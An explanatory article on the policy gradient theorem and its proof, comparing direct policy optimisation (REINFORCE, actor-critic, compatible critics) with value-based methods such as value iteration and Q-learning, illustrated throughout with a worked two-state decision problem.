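# The policy gradient theorem: optimising a policy directly or acting on learned values

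## Policies, returns and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time, all without being shown the right action. Engineers have applied it to board games, video games and autonomous vehicles, and also use it to train language models.

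An agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, usually depends on adjustable numbers. The policy gradient theorem gives the slope of the agent's expected total reward with respect to those numbers, which a learning algorithm can use to adjust them to increase that reward. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) presented this approach as an alternative to the standard one of the time, which was to estimate the value of states or actions and choose actions based on those estimates. Both approaches use the same few definitions.

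### The decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the agent observes the state sₜ of its environment and takes an action aₜ. The environment then returns a reward rₜ and moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), a reward function and a discount factor γ, which the next part explains. One must also specify where the agent starts. In most problems of interest, the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the reward function and can learn about them only by acting.

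The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, the earlier history does not affect what happens next. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the state can always include more of the past. A more serious difficulty arises when the agent sees only part of the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives the example of a robot in a maze, where many different places can look the same.

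In a problem with two states, we can calculate everything that follows by hand. The agent starts in state A and can choose "stop" or "go" in each state. In A, "stop" ends the episode (one complete run) with a reward of 1, while "go" gives no reward and leads to state B. In B, "go" gives a reward of 4 and "stop" gives 0, and both end the episode. The transitions are all certain, so any randomness comes from the agent's choices.

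A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in each state. A policy could use the agent's whole history, but Ding notes that the current state is enough for an optimal policy if the transitions and rewards depend only on the current state and action and do not change over time. If there are also finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. This assumes that the agent sees the state and can choose its action in each state separately.

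A policy that learns by small adjustments has parameters, collectively denoted θ. A common form is the softmax policy, which gives each action a score and chooses it with probability proportional to the exponential of that score. If there are two actions, with scores of 4 and 6, their probabilities are about 0.12 and 0.88. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 104 and 106 would give the same policy.

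In the two-state problem, the policy has one parameter, p. The agent chooses "go" with probability p whether it is in A or B, so it cannot always choose "stop" in one state and always choose "go" in the other. This restriction does not lower the best achievable return, since the best plan is to go both times, but it matters a good deal during learning.

### Return and discounting

The agent's aim is to collect a large return, which is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, with later rewards counting for less:

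Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The return can be written recursively as Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, the next reward plus the discounted return from the following step.

According to Murphy, discounting keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues at each step, which gives a typical lifetime of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. When every episode ends after a known number of steps, γ can be 1, as in the two-state problem.

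Since both the agent and its environment may behave randomly, what the agent can maximise is the expected return from the start, J. The two-state problem allows only three episodes:

| Episode | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" in A | 1 − p | 1 |
| "go" in A, "stop" in B | p(1 − p) | 0 |
| "go" in A, "go" in B | p² | 4 |

Multiplying each return by its probability and adding up gives

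J = 1 − p + 4p².

An agent that always stops (p = 0) gets 1, and one that always goes (p = 1) gets 4. At p = 0.5 the expected return is 1.5. At p = 0.1 it is 0.94, which is worse than never going, because the agent sometimes gives up the sure reward in A and then usually stops in B and gets nothing.

In principle, the same calculation works in any MDP. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the action probability π(aₜ|sₜ) and the transition probability P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) at every step. The agent controls only the π factors. J is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by their probabilities. A problem of realistic size has far too many episodes to list, so a learning algorithm has to estimate J and its slope from the episodes the agent experiences.

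### Values, advantages and visits

J is a single number for the whole policy, so identifying which decisions are responsible for it requires numbers for particular states and actions.

The simplest case has only one state. Döring and Kassing, in *The Mathematics of Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a student who picks one of four dishes in the university canteen every day. The value of a dish is the average quality of the meal, and the student can learn it only by eating. Once there are several states, an action also affects where the agent goes next, and its value has to include the rewards that come later. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the expected return from s when the agent follows the policy from the outset:

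Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Two equations connect them. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a), summed over the actions a.

The value of an action is its expected immediate reward, r(s, a), plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′.

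Substituting one into the other gives the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of its successors. For a short problem one can solve it by starting at the end and working back. The advantage is the difference between the two kinds of value,

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

and it measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the advantages in a state always come to zero.

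When p = 0.5, "go" is worth 4 in B and "stop" is worth 0, so V(B) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. In A, "stop" is worth 1, while "go" gives no immediate reward but leads to B, so it is worth V(B) = 2. Therefore V(A) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which equals J because every episode starts in A.

| State | Action | Q | V | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| A | stop | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
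| B | go | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| B | stop | 0 | 2 | −2 |

These values hold only for the policy with p = 0.5. For p = 0.1, V(B) falls to 0.4, and "go" in A is then worth 0.4 against 1 for "stop". The move itself is the same, but the agent now behaves differently once it reaches B. "Go" is the better action in A only when p is above one quarter. The optimal action value, Q∗, does not depend on the agent's current behaviour, because it assumes the best possible behaviour after the first action. Here Q∗(A, go) = 4, because an agent that plays optimally in B is certain to collect 4.

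The last quantity is the state visitation, a measure of how often the agent meets each state under its policy, with later visits discounted. *Policy as Data* (2026) uses the normalised form

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), summed over all steps t,

in which the factor 1 − γ makes the weights of all the states add up to one. Other authors leave that factor out, as *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Adam-type Reinforcement Learning Algorithms under Markovian Sampling* (2020) does. Both conventions are common, and a reader who compares formulas from different papers should expect a stray constant for this reason. With γ = 1 the normalised form breaks down, and for the two-state problem it is simpler to count visits per episode: one to A, and p on average to B.

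That count shows why the slope of J takes work to find. Raising p makes the agent choose "go" more often when in B, and it also brings the agent to B more often. The effect on visits is easy to see in this problem, but in general it depends on transition probabilities that the agent does not know.

### Function approximation and bootstrapping

A table with four entries holds every action value in the two-state problem. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and a computer that updated a million table entries a second would need about three million years to go through them once. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has fewer parameters than there are states. The formula can be a weighted sum of features of the state or a neural network, and using a neural network is called deep reinforcement learning. Because states share parameters, experience in one state carries over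 to others, including states the agent has never visited. But correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for many others, and usually no setting of the parameters gives the correct value in every state. Policies can share parameters across states too, as in the two-state problem, where a single p governs both A and B.

Bootstrapping means updating a value estimate towards a target that itself contains a value estimate. The alternative is to wait until the episode is over and move the estimate for each visited state towards the return that actually followed, which is the Monte Carlo approach. A bootstrapping agent needs only one step. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, it applies the rule

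V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where η is a small step size. This is temporal-difference learning, and the same idea works for action values. Suppose that p = 0.5, that the agent already has the correct estimate V(B) = 2, and that it now goes from A to B. A Monte Carlo target for "go" in A will be 4 half the time and 0 the other half, depending on what the agent does next. The bootstrapped target is 2 every time. It is free of noise, and here it is also correct, but only because the estimate for B is correct. If that estimate still stood at an initial value of 0, the target would be 0 too, and the error in B would spread to A.

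### Two ways to a better policy

An agent can use these quantities to improve its behaviour in two ways. Direct policy optimisation changes the policy's own parameters to raise the expected return; in the two-state problem, it adjusts p. Value-based control learns the action values and takes the action with the highest estimate. This greedy policy needs no parameters beyond those of the value estimates. For p = 0.5, the values of "go" and "stop" are 2 and 1 in A, and 4 and 0 in B, so a greedy agent chooses "go" in both states and receives a return of 4. Since a greedy agent may never try an action whose value it has underestimated, learners often follow an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the action with the higher estimate has a probability of 0.95, because the random draw picks it half the time.

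This division is standard. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, call the two families value-based methods and policy search, and Murphy's overview sorts the common algorithms the same way. Q-learning, which estimates Q∗ from experience, is value-based. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the classic example of direct policy optimisation. It runs whole episodes and adjusts the policy according to the returns, without learning any value function. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a paper on a method from finance, cites REINFORCE to show that the definition of reinforcement learning requires neither a value function nor a Bellman equation.

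However, many algorithms learn both a policy and a value function. In an actor-critic method, a learned value function (the critic) helps train the policy (the actor). Buffet and colleagues classify such methods as policy search because the learned values guide changes in the policy. Murphy also lists them as policy-based, although several algorithms in that group learn a full Q function, as Q-learning does.

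## The case for optimising the policy: the theorem and its proof

An agent that adjusts its policy directly needs to know which way to adjust it. Let ∇J be the gradient of the expected return, meaning the list of its derivatives with respect to each of the policy's parameters θ. The learning rule is then

θ ← θ + α∇J,

where α is a small step size. Sutton and colleagues preferred this rule to acting greedily on estimated values, partly because it is smooth. A small change in θ makes only a small change in the action probabilities and in how often the agent visits each state, whereas an arbitrarily small change in an estimated value can switch a greedy agent from one action to another. They also objected that greedy policies are deterministic, while the best policy is often random, as can happen when the agent sees only part of the state. But the rule is useful only if the agent can estimate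 ∇J from its own experience, and it is not obvious that it can.

### The obstacle

A change in the policy alters both the agent's actions and its visits to each state. To separate the two effects, write J as the number of visits to each state multiplied by the expected reward per visit:

J = Σ d(s) Σ π(a|s) r(s, a),

where the first sum runs over states and the second over actions. Here d(s) is the state visitation without the factor 1 − γ. The product rule gives

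∇J = Σ ∇d(s) Σ π(a|s) r(s, a) + Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) r(s, a).

The second part is easy to estimate. The agent can differentiate π because it has the formula for π, it visits states in proportion to d (apart from the discounting), and it observes the rewards. The first part is harder because it contains ∇d(s), which depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The agent could instead nudge each parameter in turn, run many episodes each time and compare the results, but a neural network may have millions of parameters.

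Leaving out the first part can give the slope the wrong sign. In the two-state problem, J = 1 − p + 4p², so the true slope is 8p − 1. The second part of the formula contributes −1 in A, because the agent gives up the sure reward more often as p rises, and 4p in B. At p = 0.2 these add up to −0.2, so an agent that relied on them alone would lower p. The true slope there is +0.6, because raising p also leads to more visits to B, which adds the missing 0.8.

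### The theorem

Sutton and colleagues proved that

∇J = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a).

This is the policy gradient theorem. It holds for any MDP and any policy that is differentiable in θ. Compared with the previous formula, the action value Q has taken the place of the immediate reward r, and the term with ∇d(s) has gone. (With the normalised form of d, the right-hand side has to be divided by 1 − γ.)

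The two-state problem provides a check. A small increase in p raises the probability of "go" and lowers that of "stop" by the same amount, so ∇π is +1 for "go" and −1 for "stop". The inner sum in each state is therefore the value of "go" minus the value of "stop". At p = 0.5:

| State | Visits per episode | Inner sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 2 |

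The total is 3, which equals 8p − 1 at p = 0.5.

The same formula covers an agent that runs forever and cares about its average reward per step, ρ, with no discounting. Two of the symbols then change their meaning. The weight d(s) becomes the long-run share of time that the agent spends in s, which Sutton and colleagues assume exists and does not depend on the starting state. Q(s, a) becomes the total amount by which the rewards after taking a in s are expected to exceed the average:

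Q(s, a) = Σ E[rₜ − ρ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a], summed over all later steps.

### The proof

The 1999 paper proves the discounted case in a few lines, one of which condenses "several steps of unrolling". Lehmann (2024) writes out those steps for the undiscounted case in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and the discounted version below takes them in the same order.

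Begin with the value of a state as the average of its action values:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a).

Both factors depend on θ. The policy does so directly, and Q does so because it assumes that the agent follows the policy after the first action. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

∇V(s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a) + Σ π(a|s) ∇Q(s, a).

The first term is the inner sum of the theorem. Call it g(s). For the second term, substitute the equation that connects Q to the values of the next states, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′). The rewards and transition probabilities belong to the environment and do not change with θ, so only V(s′) has a derivative:

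∇Q(s, a) = γ Σ P(s′|s, a) ∇V(s′).

Putting this back, and writing P(s′|s) for the probability that the agent moves from s to s′ in one step under its policy, gives

∇V(s) = g(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) ∇V(s′).

This has the form of the Bellman equation, with g(s) where the reward would be and ∇V where V would be. One can unroll it in the same way. The ∇V(s′) on the right equals g(s′) plus a discounted average of ∇V one step further on, and so forth. After k substitutions,

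∇V(s₀) = g(s₀) + γE[g(s₁)] + … + γᵏ⁻¹E[g(sₖ₋₁)] + γᵏE[∇V(sₖ)].

The last term disappears as k grows if γ is below 1 and the derivatives are bounded. In a problem with episodes, it disappears when the episode ends. This leaves a sum of g over all the states the agent may pass through. Collecting the terms for a particular state s gives d(s) g(s), where d(s) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s). Since J is the value of the starting state, ∇J = Σ d(s) g(s), which is the theorem.

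The proof never differentiates the visitation d(s), which appears only at the end as a name for the accumulated weights. For p = 0.5, the recursion gives ∇V(B) = g(B) = 4 and ∇V(A) = g(A) + 0.5 × ∇V(B) = 1 + 2 = 3.

For the average reward, the equation for Q contains −ρ and no discount factor, so the same steps lead to

∇ρ = g(s) + Σ P(s′|s) ∇V(s′) − ∇V(s).

We now average both sides over the long-run distribution d. If the state follows d at one step, it also follows d at the next, so the two terms with ∇V have the same average and cancel. This leaves ∇ρ = Σ d(s) g(s).

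We can check this case too by sending the agent back to A whenever an episode ends. At p = 0.5, it spends two thirds of its steps in A and one third in B, and its average reward is 1 per step. "Go" and "stop" are now equally good in A, because going earns 1 more in reward on average but takes one more step. The inner sums are 0 for A and 4 for B, so the slope is 4/3. Directly differentiating the average reward, (1 − p + 4p²)/(1 + p), gives the same slope.

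### What happened to the change in visits

The formula still includes the policy's effect on the visits, because the action value Q counts all the rewards that follow an action, including those in the states it leads to. In the two-state problem at p = 0.5, "go" in A has a value of 2, all from rewards collected in B. Under the first decomposition, the same 2 was the contribution of the extra visits to B. The agent therefore does not need the transition probabilities, but it now has to find out the action values.

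A second explanation comes from Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, an earlier paper on agents that see only part of the state. They compared two policies instead of differentiating one. The new policy's gain in average reward over the old one is exactly the old policy's advantages, averaged over the actions and states of the new policy. The same holds for the return per episode. Suppose that p rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + h. Averaged over the new action probabilities, the old advantages come to h in A and 4h in B. The new policy visits A once and B 0.5 + h times, so the gain is

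h + (0.5 + h) × 4h = 3h + 4h².

The slope of 3 comes from the old number of visits. The additional visits contribute only to the 4h² term, which is negligible for a small step. The old advantages average to zero under the old policy, so their average under a slightly different policy is small. The change in visits is also small and multiplies that average, so its effect is negligible.

Cao and Chen (1997), in *Perturbation Realization, Potentials, and Sensitivity Analysis of Markov Processes*, arrived at a related formula from the engineering of queues and similar systems. They wanted to estimate the derivative of a system's long-run performance with respect to its transition rates from a single run. Their intuition, perhaps the easiest to remember, is that a slight change in the rates occasionally diverts the system into a state it would not otherwise have entered. Each diversion has a total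 effect equal to the difference between two "potentials", which play the role of state values. If the change is small enough, diversions are so rare that the effect of one dies out before the next occurs. The derivative is then the frequency of diversions multiplied by their average effect.

Marbach and Tsitsiklis (1998), in *Simulation-Based Optimization of Markov Reward Processes*, used a variant of this formula to build a learning algorithm. They remarked that the gradient of the average reward does not contain derivatives of the long-run state probabilities, although one might expect it to, and that this greatly helps in estimating it by simulation. Sutton and colleagues credited Marbach and Tsitsiklis with the first discussion of this form of the gradient for the average reward, based on related expressions from Jaakkola and colleagues and from Cao and Chen. They also wrote that Ronald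 Williams's earlier theory could be read as implying the theorem. Their contribution to the formula itself was therefore a version for a fixed starting state and a simpler proof. *Basic ideas for event based optimization of markov systems* also bases policy gradients on Cao and Chen's derivative formula. It derives policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and making it greedy, from the companion formula for the difference between two policies.

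### REINFORCE

The theorem sums over every action in a state, but an agent takes only one action at a time. The derivative of a logarithm solves this problem. Since ∇ln π = ∇π/π, one can replace ∇π by π∇ln π:

∇J = Σ d(s) Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) ∇ln π(a|s).

Each term now has the weight d(s)π(a|s), which is how often the agent visits s and takes action a there. The agent produces these weights by acting, so it does not have to calculate them. The division by π inside ∇ln π corrects for the agent trying its preferred actions more often. If p is 0.9, the agent chooses "go" nine times as often as "stop", but for the same value, each "stop" has nine times the effect on the sum.

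The agent does not know Q(s, a) either, but the return that follows the action equals Q(s, a) on average. Putting the return in its place gives REINFORCE. At the end of each episode, the agent makes the update

θ ← θ + α Σ γᵗGₜ∇ln π(aₜ|sₜ), summed over the steps of the episode.

The factor γᵗ is there because d discounts later visits. Moving θ along ∇ln π(aₜ|sₜ) makes the agent's action more probable, so a large return raises the probability of the actions that came before it. The episodes have to come from the current policy because d and Q depend on that policy, so REINFORCE is an on-policy method.

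For the two-state problem at p = 0.5, ∇ln π is 2 for "go" and −2 for "stop". An episode that stops in A gives an estimate of −2 for the slope. Going and then stopping gives 0, and going twice gives 2 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 16. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the estimates average 3, which is the true slope. But no single episode gives an estimate close to 3, and half of all episodes give one with the wrong sign.

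Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, had reached this method without the theorem. In his networks, each unit produces a random output and then all units receive the same reward. He proved that his updates follow the gradient on average, although no unit computes it. REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", where the eligibility is ∇ln π. Most of his results concern tasks with immediate reward. In his version for episodes, a single reward arrives at the end and multiplies the sum of the eligibilities of all the steps.

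Williams found REINFORCE generally very slow even when it succeeded, and slower still with episodes, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything the agent did. He had no general proof that it converges. In the simplest case he could analyse, a choice between two actions, the average update always favours the better action, but the learner can still end up always taking the worse one. Seven years later, Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with value functions and had received little attention. They concluded that a learned value function seems essential for rapid learning, so they argued for learning values as well and using them to train the policy.

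### Baselines, advantages and the actor-critic update

The simplest use of a value function is as a baseline. The agent subtracts some quantity b(s) from the return before the update, so that Gₜ − b(sₜ) takes the place of Gₜ. This leaves the average update unchanged provided that b does not depend on the action. The proof needs only the fact that probabilities add up to one. In any state, the baseline contributes on average

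Σ π(a|s) ∇ln π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇(Σ π(a|s)) = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

The baseline can even be random, as Lehmann notes, and it need not be accurate. Its accuracy affects only the noise.

An example from Williams shows how much the noise matters. Suppose there are two actions and both bring a positive reward. Without a baseline, every update makes the action just taken more probable, so the learner drifts like a random walk biased towards the better action. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update makes the better action more probable. Williams reported that a baseline adapted to recent rewards can greatly speed up learning, though his theory gave no grounds for choosing one baseline over another.

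Lehmann gives an approximate argument for setting b(s) to V(s). If one treats the size of ∇ln π as unrelated to the size of the return, the noise is smallest when b(s) is the least-squares fit to the returns from s, which is their average, V(s). The value of b(s) that exactly minimises the noise is different and harder to estimate. According to Williams, simulations by Peter Dayan suggested that it brings only a slight improvement over the mean reward.

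With V(s) as the baseline, the quantity that multiplies ∇ln π is on average Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage. An agent that knew the advantages could use them in place of the returns, and this would remove more of the noise. The slope estimates from the three episodes of the two-state problem, at p = 0.5, are as follows:

| Episode | Probability | Return | Return minus V | Exact advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
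| "stop" in A | 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| "go" in A, "stop" in B | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| "go" in A, "go" in B | 0.25 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| Average | | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | | 57 | 12 | 4 |

All three methods are correct on average. With the baseline, no estimate has the wrong sign, and the variance falls from 57 to 12. Exact advantages reduce the variance to 4, and the remaining noise comes only from whether the agent reaches B.

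In practice the agent has to learn the values too, and this leads to the basic actor-critic update. The critic learns V by temporal-difference learning, which corrects V(s) after each step by a fraction of the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The actor uses the same error in place of the advantage:

θ ← θ + αδ∇ln π(a|s),

with a further factor γᵗ if there is discounting.

If V is correct, the average of δ after taking a in s is exactly the advantage of a.

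An error in the baseline V(s) still leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but an error in V(s′), which stands in for the rewards still to come, can bias it. Suppose the critic has the correct value of 1.5 for A but still has its initial value of 0 for B. Going from A to B then gives δ = 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, so the actor makes "go" less probable in A, although its advantage there is +0.5.

### Compatible features

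Sutton and colleagues showed that an actor can use a critic that isn't accurate. Let f(s, a) be a critic with its own parameters w, used in place of Q(s, a). The gradient stays exact under two conditions.

The first is that the critic has finished learning, in the sense that its squared error has reached a local minimum when one weights states and actions by how often the agent meets them:

Σ d(s) Σ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − f(s, a)] ∂f(s, a)/∂w = 0.

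The second is that the critic is compatible with the policy, which means that its derivatives with respect to w equal the derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to θ:

∂f(s, a)/∂w = ∇ln π(a|s).

To see why this is enough, put the second equation into the first. As π∇ln π = ∇π, the result is

Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − f(s, a)] = 0.

The left-hand side is the difference between the true gradient and the gradient computed with f, so the two are equal. The critic may still have errors, but they cancel out of the gradient.

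In the two-state problem, such a critic gets the advantages wrong in both states but still gives the exact gradient. The policy has a single parameter, so a compatible critic has a single weight, and at p = 0.5 it must assign 2w to "go" and −2w to "stop" in both states. The true advantages of "go" are 0.5 in A and 2 in B, so no value of w fits both. With the states weighted by visits, 1 for A and 0.5 for B, the best fit is w = 0.5. The critic then estimates the advantage of "go" as 1 in both states, which is twice the true value in A and half of it in B. Its estimates for "go" and "stop" differ by 2 in each state, so the gradient is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, the exact value. This result depends on weighting the fit by visits. A critic fitted with equal weight on A and B would estimate the advantage as 1.25 and give a gradient of 3.75.

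For a softmax policy whose scores are weighted sums of features x(s, a), the gradient of the log-probability is the feature vector of the chosen action minus the policy's average feature vector in that state. A compatible critic is a weighted sum of these centred features. Its estimates average to zero under the policy in every state, so Sutton and colleagues suggested viewing it as an approximation of the advantage rather than of Q. It has to get the relative values of the actions right within each state, but not the state's overall value.

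Konda and Tsitsiklis reached the same result independently in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, and the two papers appeared in the same conference proceedings and acknowledge each other. Konda and Tsitsiklis treat Q as a vector with one entry for every state-action pair. Each component of the gradient is an inner product of Q with a vector of log-probability derivatives, and there is one such vector for each policy parameter. The part of Q that is perpendicular to all of these vectors has no effect on the gradient, so the critic needs to learn only the projection of Q onto the space they span, whose dimension is small compared with the number of states. Konda and Tsitsiklis also let the critic have more features than this minimum. For some values of θ, the required features can come close to zero or nearly duplicate one another, which makes the fit unstable, and additional features may help.

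Few critics meet the compatibility condition, however. Sutton and colleagues cite in a footnote Tsitsiklis's observation that a critic linear in these features may be the only kind that does. The right-hand side of the condition, ∇ln π(a|s), does not contain w, so the critic's derivative with respect to w cannot change with w, and the critic must be linear in w. The policy can still be a neural network. The critic is then a weighted sum of that network's log-probability derivatives, with one weight per policy parameter. A critic that is a separate neural network does not generally meet the condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that the gradient is exact.

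### Convergence

The exact gradient allowed Sutton and colleagues to prove a convergence result that value-based methods with function approximation lacked. Their procedure alternates between two steps. It first fits a compatible critic to the current policy until the condition on its squared error holds, and then moves θ a short way along the gradient computed with that critic. They proved that the gradient of the policy's performance tends to zero, whatever the starting point, under these conditions:

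- the policy and the critic are differentiable and compatible
- the second derivatives of the action probabilities with respect to θ are bounded
- the rewards are bounded
- the step sizes shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

The last condition keeps the policy from stalling before it reaches a point where the gradient is zero. The proof is short: compatibility ensures that each step follows the true gradient, the bounds keep the gradient from changing too abruptly, and a standard theorem on gradient methods then establishes convergence.

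Sutton and colleagues described this as the first proof that a form of policy iteration with general differentiable function approximation converges to a locally optimal policy. Marbach and Tsitsiklis had already proved convergence for a gradient method without a learned value function. Two other methods of the time also had convergence guarantees, but neither leads to a locally optimal policy in general. They were Leemon Baird and Andrew Moore's VAPS, which optimises a mixture of performance and value accuracy, and Geoffrey Gordon's fitted value iteration.

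The procedure is idealised because it uses exact sums over all states and a critic that has converged before every actor step. Konda and Tsitsiklis analysed algorithms closer to what an agent can do, in which actor and critic learn together from a single simulated run. The actor's step sizes become vanishingly small relative to the critic's, so the policy changes slowly enough for the critic's estimates to keep up. With a critic that does not bootstrap, they proved that the gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero, and that it converges to zero if the policy parameters stay bounded. With a bootstrapping critic, they could guarantee only that the gradient repeatedly falls below a bound that depends on how much the critic bootstraps. They still expected the bootstrapping version to do better in practice because its estimates are less noisy.

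These results are all local, and the gradient can also be zero at a poor policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings as a weakness of reinforcement learning.

### Why a greedy policy has no such formula

An agent cannot use the theorem to adjust a value function so that the greedy policy based on it earns more. The theorem requires a policy that is differentiable in its parameters, and a greedy policy, whose parameters are those of the value estimates, is not. For almost all parameter values, one action has the highest estimate, and a sufficiently small change in the parameters leaves it the highest. The action probabilities then stay at 1 and 0, so their derivative is zero and the formula gives zero. At a tie, which is the only place where the policy changes, the probabilities jump,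 so they have no derivative and the formula is undefined.

In the two-state problem, let the parameter w be the estimated value of "go" minus that of "stop", shared by both states. A greedy agent receives a return of 4 for every positive w and 1 for every negative w. The graph of J against w is therefore two flat lines with a step at zero, and the agent has no slope to follow towards the step. The lines are also flat for an ε-greedy agent, which explores at random. With ε = 0.1, p is 0.95 for positive w and 0.05 for negative w, so the returns are 3.66 and 0.96. A softmax policy with w as the difference between its two scores replaces the step with a smooth curve, whose slope the agent can use to adjust w.

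Value-based methods can learn without this slope, because they correct their value estimates and derive the policy from them. Sutton and colleagues saw a difficulty in proving that this process converges. They cited work showing that Q-learning, Sarsa (a related method) and dynamic programming can fail to converge to any policy in simple MDPs with simple function approximators, even when the learner finds the best available approximation before each change of policy. A better fit does not remove the problem, because when two actions have nearly equal estimated values, a small change in the estimates can still switch the agent's action, which changes the states and returns it uses to form its next estimates.

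## The case for learning action values and acting greedily

Sutton and colleagues' objection concerns approximate values. If an agent knows the exact value of every action in every state under its current policy, acting greedily never makes the policy worse, and repeating this with the new policy's values leads to the best possible policy, not just a locally optimal one. Q-learning can learn exact action values from experience gathered by any policy that keeps trying all the actions.

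### The Bellman optimality equation

The Bellman equation of a policy averages over the actions the policy might take next. The Bellman optimality equation puts a maximum in place of that average:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) max Q∗(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′. An agent that knows Q∗ can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

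Q∗ appears on both sides of the equation, but value iteration can solve it. The method starts with any table of estimates, calculates the right-hand side for every state and action, puts the results into a new table, then repeats. Ding's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard proof that each round multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ.

Suppose every entry is within e of its correct value. The highest entry in each state is then within e of the correct maximum, because changing every number in a list by at most e cannot change the largest by more than e. Averaging over next states does not increase the error, the rewards add no error, and discounting multiplies the error by γ. Every entry of the new table is therefore within γe of its correct value. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its original size. The same argument shows that the equation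 has only one solution, because a round would bring two different solutions closer together, but a round leaves every solution unchanged.

In the two-state problem γ is 1, so the argument does not apply, but two rounds are enough because every episode ends within two steps. If all the estimates start at 0, the first round gives the correct values of 4 for "go" in B and 1 for "stop" in A, and the second gives the correct value of 4 for "go" in A.

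### Why a greedy step never makes a policy worse

An agent can also learn the action values of its current policy and then act greedily on them. According to the formula of Jaakkola and colleagues, the new policy's gain is the sum of the old policy's advantages over the states and actions that the new policy encounters. Under the old policy, the advantages in each state average to zero, so the best action's advantage cannot be negative. The greedy policy always takes the best action, so it performs at least as well as the old policy.

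At p = 0.5, the advantages are 0.5 in A and 2 in B. The greedy policy improves on the old return of 1.5 by their sum, 2.5.

Starting from p = 0.1 is harder. The slope of J there is −0.2, so an agent that follows the gradient lowers p until it always stops, with a return of 1. The greedy agent also chooses "stop" in A at first, because "go" is worth only 0.4 under the old policy, but it chooses "go" in B. When it evaluates this new policy, B is worth 4, so "go" in A is worth 4 too, and the second greedy step gives the optimal policy. That second step depends on having correct values for B, which the agent had stopped visiting.

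Policy iteration, which repeats these two steps, cannot stop at a suboptimal policy if the values are exact. If a greedy step brings no improvement in any state, the best action in each state is worth exactly V(s). The values then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so the policy is optimal. Every earlier round raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so no policy repeats. Finitely many states and actions allow only finitely many deterministic policies, so the process must end.

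### Q-learning

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities and expected rewards, which the agent usually does not know. Shen (2023), in *Lecture 17*, slides for a machine learning course at MIT, derives Q-learning by replacing these averages with a single observed reward r and next state s′. Overwriting the old estimate with r + γ max Q(s′, a′) would make it depend too much on the latest sample, so the agent moves it only part of the way:

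Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

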